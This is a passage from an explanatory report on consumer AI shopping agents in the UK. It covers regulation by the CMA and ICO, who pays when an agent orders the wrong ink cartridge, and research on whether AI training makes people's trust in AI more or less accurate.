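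A spending limit wouldn't have stopped the £22 cartridge, and an agent could make many small mistakes without reaching its limit. Undo periods cover those mistakes better, although the case for them is based more on this kind of reasoning than on experiments with shopping agents. They also have to be easy to use. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports a survey in which 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after a single mistake.

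British regulators broadly favour selective approval. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), recommends detailed logs and mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions. It also warns that people who delegate for a long time may get worse at spotting errors. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, wants approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. But the ICO also thinks agents may have to show extra prompts and notices as they work so that people understand what is happening to their data, even if this is less convenient. Too many of these could bring the fatigue back.

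### UK law in December 2026

Britain has no single law on AI agents. Older laws on data, consumer rights and financial services apply to them, with some recent changes.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on decisions that a computer makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as refusing a loan or a job. Article 22 of the UK GDPR prohibited these decisions, with narrow exceptions. The more permissive Articles 22A to 22D replaced it on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). An organisation can now make most such decisions automatically if it tells people about them, lets them respond and challenge the outcome, and provides a human to intervene on request. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

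Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO as saying that the law has moved to "a right of challenge with safeguards", so oversight comes more often after a decision than before it. A decision counts as solely automated unless a human had meaningful involvement, so a bank can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve everything the computer recommends. The experiments on automation bias suggest that meaningful involvement will be hard to demonstrate even when the employee makes an effort.

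Ruth's cartridge is too minor for these rules. They would apply if she asked her agent to find her a credit card and a lender's software rejected the application. The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

The ICO stated in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for data protection in any agent they develop, deploy or build into their systems, but acknowledged that it can be difficult to work out which company in the chain is responsible for what. Further guidance is due in spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026). Until then, the ICO and the CMA advise people to start an agent in its most limited mode and to check whether each permission covers one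 task or continues indefinitely.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), says a business is as responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The business should have a person check the agent's decisions and fix problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

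That guidance concerns agents that businesses use on their customers. On the day Muse launched, the CMA (2026) confirmed that consumer law also covers personal agents, so their terms must be fair and their makers must not mislead people. According to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), Meta amended its terms after talks with the CMA and agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO. This arrangement is a form of outside inspection.

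On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), did not change the law. It was mainly about AI that could improve itself without human direction, a much larger concern than whether shoppers approve their orders. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

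### Who pays for the wrong cartridge?

If the shop wrongly stated, in a listing or through its chatbot, that the 305 fits Ruth's printer, it is fairly clear that the shop is responsible and she can claim a refund.

If her own agent misread her request, the shop has done nothing wrong. She can still usually cancel an online order within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, under the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013. She may have to pay the return postage, and the shop can deduct money if she has opened and used the ink. The right doesn't cover fresh food, or most travel tickets and hotel bookings for fixed dates.

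A claim against the agent's maker is less certain. The CMA made Meta promise "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, Media Drum World reports, but in the same terms Meta warns that the agent can be inaccurate and may not complete actions as intended. Ruth would probably have to show that Meta had been careless, since even a carefully made agent can make a mistake. Her own approval could count against her. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", where a person with little real control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails.

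Card protection may not help either. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company jointly responsible with the seller for purchases costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, but only if the seller broke the contract or misled the buyer. A seller who delivers what the agent ordered has done neither. The consumer group Which? says it isn't yet known whether Section 75 or chargeback, a refund process run by the card networks, would cover purchases made through an AI platform. But an executive at TrueLayer, the payment company behind the pizza order, said existing buyer protection would apply if an agent ordered the wrong product.

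If Ruth sets a £50 limit and the agent spends £200, she can argue that she never authorised the payment, and banks normally have to refund unauthorised payments. But the bank might reply that she gave the agent her card. A limit that the bank itself enforces avoids this dispute because the bank blocks the payment.

Legal 500 advises companies that work with personal agents to agree on who keeps evidence of what the user asked for, what the agent did and which controls were switched on. If nobody can show whether Ruth typed 304 or 305, she will struggle to prove that the mistake wasn't hers.

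## Whether training makes people trust AI

EY recommended training as well as oversight, and called training a "critical trust enabler" in its UK release. It cited as evidence that only 23% of British respondents said they had received significant training or education in AI. Some news coverage described this as workplace training, but EY's wording would also cover a university module or an evening class.

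The 23% who reported significant training are about 230 people. If the figure held for the whole population, about 12 million British adults would have had such training, which sounds high. The sample had too many graduates, and respondents may have decided for themselves what counted as significant.

EY has not published separate trust figures for trained and untrained Britons, so the 23% can't show whether training affects trust. EY says frequent users are often the most sceptical, which doesn't fit well with the idea that familiarity with AI builds trust. Ringelheim also argued that training helps people spot errors and challenge what AI tells them, but people who notice more errors may well trust AI less.

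### Trained people in EY's survey

EY's global report links training with enthusiasm for AI. In the eight "pioneer" markets, 36% of people had received significant training, compared with 19% in the middle group and 15% in the "lagging" group. EY grouped the markets by their use of AI, use of autonomous AI and sentiment, but the groups also differ in many other ways. The pioneers include India, for example, with its many graduates. Britain doesn't fit the pattern well, because it is in the lagging group but 23% of its people had received significant training, more than the middle group's average.

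In its Australia and New Zealand report, EY compared people by how much training they said they had done. "Other markets" in the table means the 21 markets outside those two countries.

| Agreed with the statement | No training | A little | A fair amount or a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited about the future of AI, Australia | 26% | 56% | 70% |
| Excited about the future of AI, other markets | 43% | 67% | 79% |
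| Find it easy to choose the right AI tool, Australia | 24% | 52% | 74% |
| Find it easy to choose the right AI tool, other markets | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Worry that AI will cost people like them their jobs, Australia | 54% | 62% | 56% |
| Worry that AI will cost people like them their jobs, New Zealand | 55% | 50% | 59% |

None of these statements is about trust, and people can like AI without trusting it. Worry about jobs does not fall steadily with more training, and in New Zealand the people with the most training worried most.

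The large gaps in excitement could also arise without training changing anyone's mind, because people who already like AI are more likely to sign up for a course. Suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 adults are excited about AI. Half of them take a course, as do 100 of the other 600, and the course has no effect on anyone. Afterwards, 200 of the 300 trained people are excited (67%), compared with 200 of the 700 untrained people (29%), a 38-point gap that is nearly as big as Australia's.

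Age probably explains some of the link between training and enthusiasm for AI, but not all of it. Younger people tend to be keener on AI and more likely to be in education or a job that offers training. Among Australians, though, 49% of Gen Z and 31% of the oldest group thought that AI's benefits outweighed its negatives, an 18-point gap, whereas excitement differed by 44 points between the most and least trained. Type of job seems to matter even less in Australia, where the share of workers who found it easy to choose a tool ranged from 39% to 43% across EY's three kinds of role. It is harder to rule out that people already keen on AI were more likely to get training, because EY asked about training and attitudes in the same questionnaire.

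EY acknowledged part of this problem, writing that its results on choosing tools do not show that training leads directly to greater capability. But earlier in the report, it called better skills a "critical enabler of confidence, trust and perceived safety".

### People who know less about AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in most of its seven studies that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. Most people expect the opposite. When researchers asked four groups, between 64% and 74% of each predicted that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

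In six of the studies, participants took a 17- or 25-question multiple-choice test about AI. The table shows how their willingness to use AI differed with each extra correct answer.

| Participants | Measure of willingness | Difference per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for written assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool (1 to 5) | −0.09 |
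| 1,006 US adults | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI (1 to 7) | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 |
| 1,006 consumers, tasks that seem to need human qualities | Preferring AI to a human (1 to 7) | −0.12 |
| The same study, tasks that don't | Preferring AI to a human (1 to 7) | +0.08 |

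Among the 1,006 US adults, someone with ten more correct answers would score about one point lower on the seven-point scale, a substantial difference. The remaining study compared 27 countries and found a correlation of about −0.6 between AI literacy and willingness to adopt AI. This evidence is weaker because the measure of literacy included AI job titles and online programming activity, which reflect the size of a country's technology industry more than what ordinary people know.

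Tully and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that people who don't know how a chatbot writes a love poem are more likely to find it magical and feel awe, which makes them want to use it. In the study of 1,000 online participants, those who knew less about AI thought it was less capable and feared it more, yet were more willing to adopt it. Willingness to use AI is therefore a poor measure of trust.

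The effect reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. People who knew more about AI were less keen on having it write an opinion piece for a news outlet, but keener on having it check facts. The tasks EY's respondents were readiest to delegate, applying discounts and fixing billing errors, look more like checking facts than writing opinion pieces, so better knowledge might make people more willing to delegate them.

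One of the results mostly reflects that people who knew less about AI had tried more kinds of it, which doesn't mean they used ChatGPT more. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the answers of the 401 online workers and separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from four less common kinds of tool, such as image generators and health apps. The predicted chance of never having used a given kind of less common tool rose from 50% at the lowest level of AI knowledge he compared to 82% at the highest. For writing assistants it rose only from 27% to 35%, and whether that link was statistically significant depended on which other traits he took into account.

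These findings and EY's can both be true. EY asked people whether they had done any training, while Tully and colleagues tested what they knew, and someone can take a course without learning much. Neither study shows what effect training has. Tully and colleagues measured existing knowledge because knowledge is difficult to change much in a short experiment, and they called for research on what happens when people learn more.

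### More trust or better-judged trust

Training could raise trust, lower it, or help people trust AI when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) offers a way to measure the third outcome, using cases where a person and an AI first disagree. In these cases, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

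Suppose a chatbot disagrees with someone 100 times and is right 80 times. The invented figures below show two ways a course could change how that person responds.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 10% |
| After a course that makes them warier of everything | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 40% |
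| After a course that helps them spot errors | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 10% |

Both courses lead the person to accept fewer answers, so a survey might find that trust fell after either one. But after the first course, the person rejects 24 correct answers to avoid six wrong ones, while the second helps them avoid ten wrong answers without rejecting any correct ones. Training should aim for the second result, whether or not it raises the trust in AI that people report in surveys.

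*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that learning about AI adjusts trust rather than simply increasing it. In one study it cites, people with stronger general digital skills had more trust in medical AI, while those who knew more about AI itself had less.

### Experiments that taught people about AI

The few experiments that have tested training directly give little evidence that it raises trust. In a randomised trial with about 600 people, researchers used either an animation or a set of images to teach some of them about using ChatGPT for health questions. Both groups then knew more about ChatGPT and trusted it less than people who had no lesson. They were also less willing to ask it higher-risk health questions, scoring 2.4 and 2.7 out of 5 compared with 3.1 for those with no lesson, but were just as willing to ask lower-risk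 ones. That is close to well-judged trust, though the researchers measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether understanding how a chatbot is made helps people resist persuasion. The 274 American participants either watched a video on the history of AI or acted as a language model in training, predicting words and choosing the answers that people would prefer. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to give to charity, hand over money for no particular reason, or book a featured hotel.

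The role-play cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%, although the plausible range runs from almost no effect to a cut of about two-thirds. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.1 to 4.7 out of 7 after the role-play and from 4.9 to 4.5 after the video. Persuasion fell even for the charity, so some of the effect may have been general wariness. The role-play may also have improved people's judgement, since among those who paid, the role-play group gave more on average to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot that had no good reason for asking ($43 against $61).

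A lesson can also make people worse at using AI. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly chose some final-year school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. Overall, they followed the wrong advice in 52% of cases, and the lesson didn't reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary, it did make them ignore correct advice more often. Encouraging people to distrust AI may not help either. In the four experiments of *Interacting with fallible AI*, it did not improve their performance with an AI that misclassified images.

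Practice looks more promising than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, some of whom had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised writing questions for a chatbot, judging its answers and deciding whether to ask again. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to work on science problems, and the researchers gave them some deliberately vague questions to ask it. Pupils who had done the workshop followed up 59% of the vague questions they used, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop group was also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and got slightly higher marks.

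The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Two days is also too short to show a lasting change. The pupils' ratings of their own AI knowledge and attitudes predicted their behaviour poorly. The same may be true of the adults who told EY they found it easy to choose the right tool.

Confidence can even grow faster than skill. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports research in which everyone who used ChatGPT for a task overestimated how well they had done, and people who knew more about AI overestimated by more than novices. EY lists feeling in control among the benefits of training, but a course that gives people that feeling could therefore make them check AI's output less.

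### Britain's national AI skills programme

The British government aims to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030, nearly a third of the workforce. The programme began in June 2025 as a partnership with companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM, with a first target of 7.5 million workers. In January 2026, as EY was finishing its interviews, the government raised the target and offered free online courses to every adult. Some of the courses take less than 20 minutes and teach basic workplace uses such as drafting text.

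When the government raised the target, it reported that the partnership had already delivered a million courses. One person can take several, so the number of people trained may have been lower. If EY's 23% is roughly right, most of the people in that group learned about AI outside the partnership.

Counting courses doesn't measure whether people got better at recognising an AI's mistakes. A short course on drafting emails may get more people using AI without improving their judgement. The experiments suggest that people need practice with answers that are sometimes wrong. The government could test the effect of a course by inviting randomly chosen adults to enrol. A few months later, it could ask both the invited and uninvited adults how far they trust AI, then give them 20 chatbot answers to check, half of them wrong.
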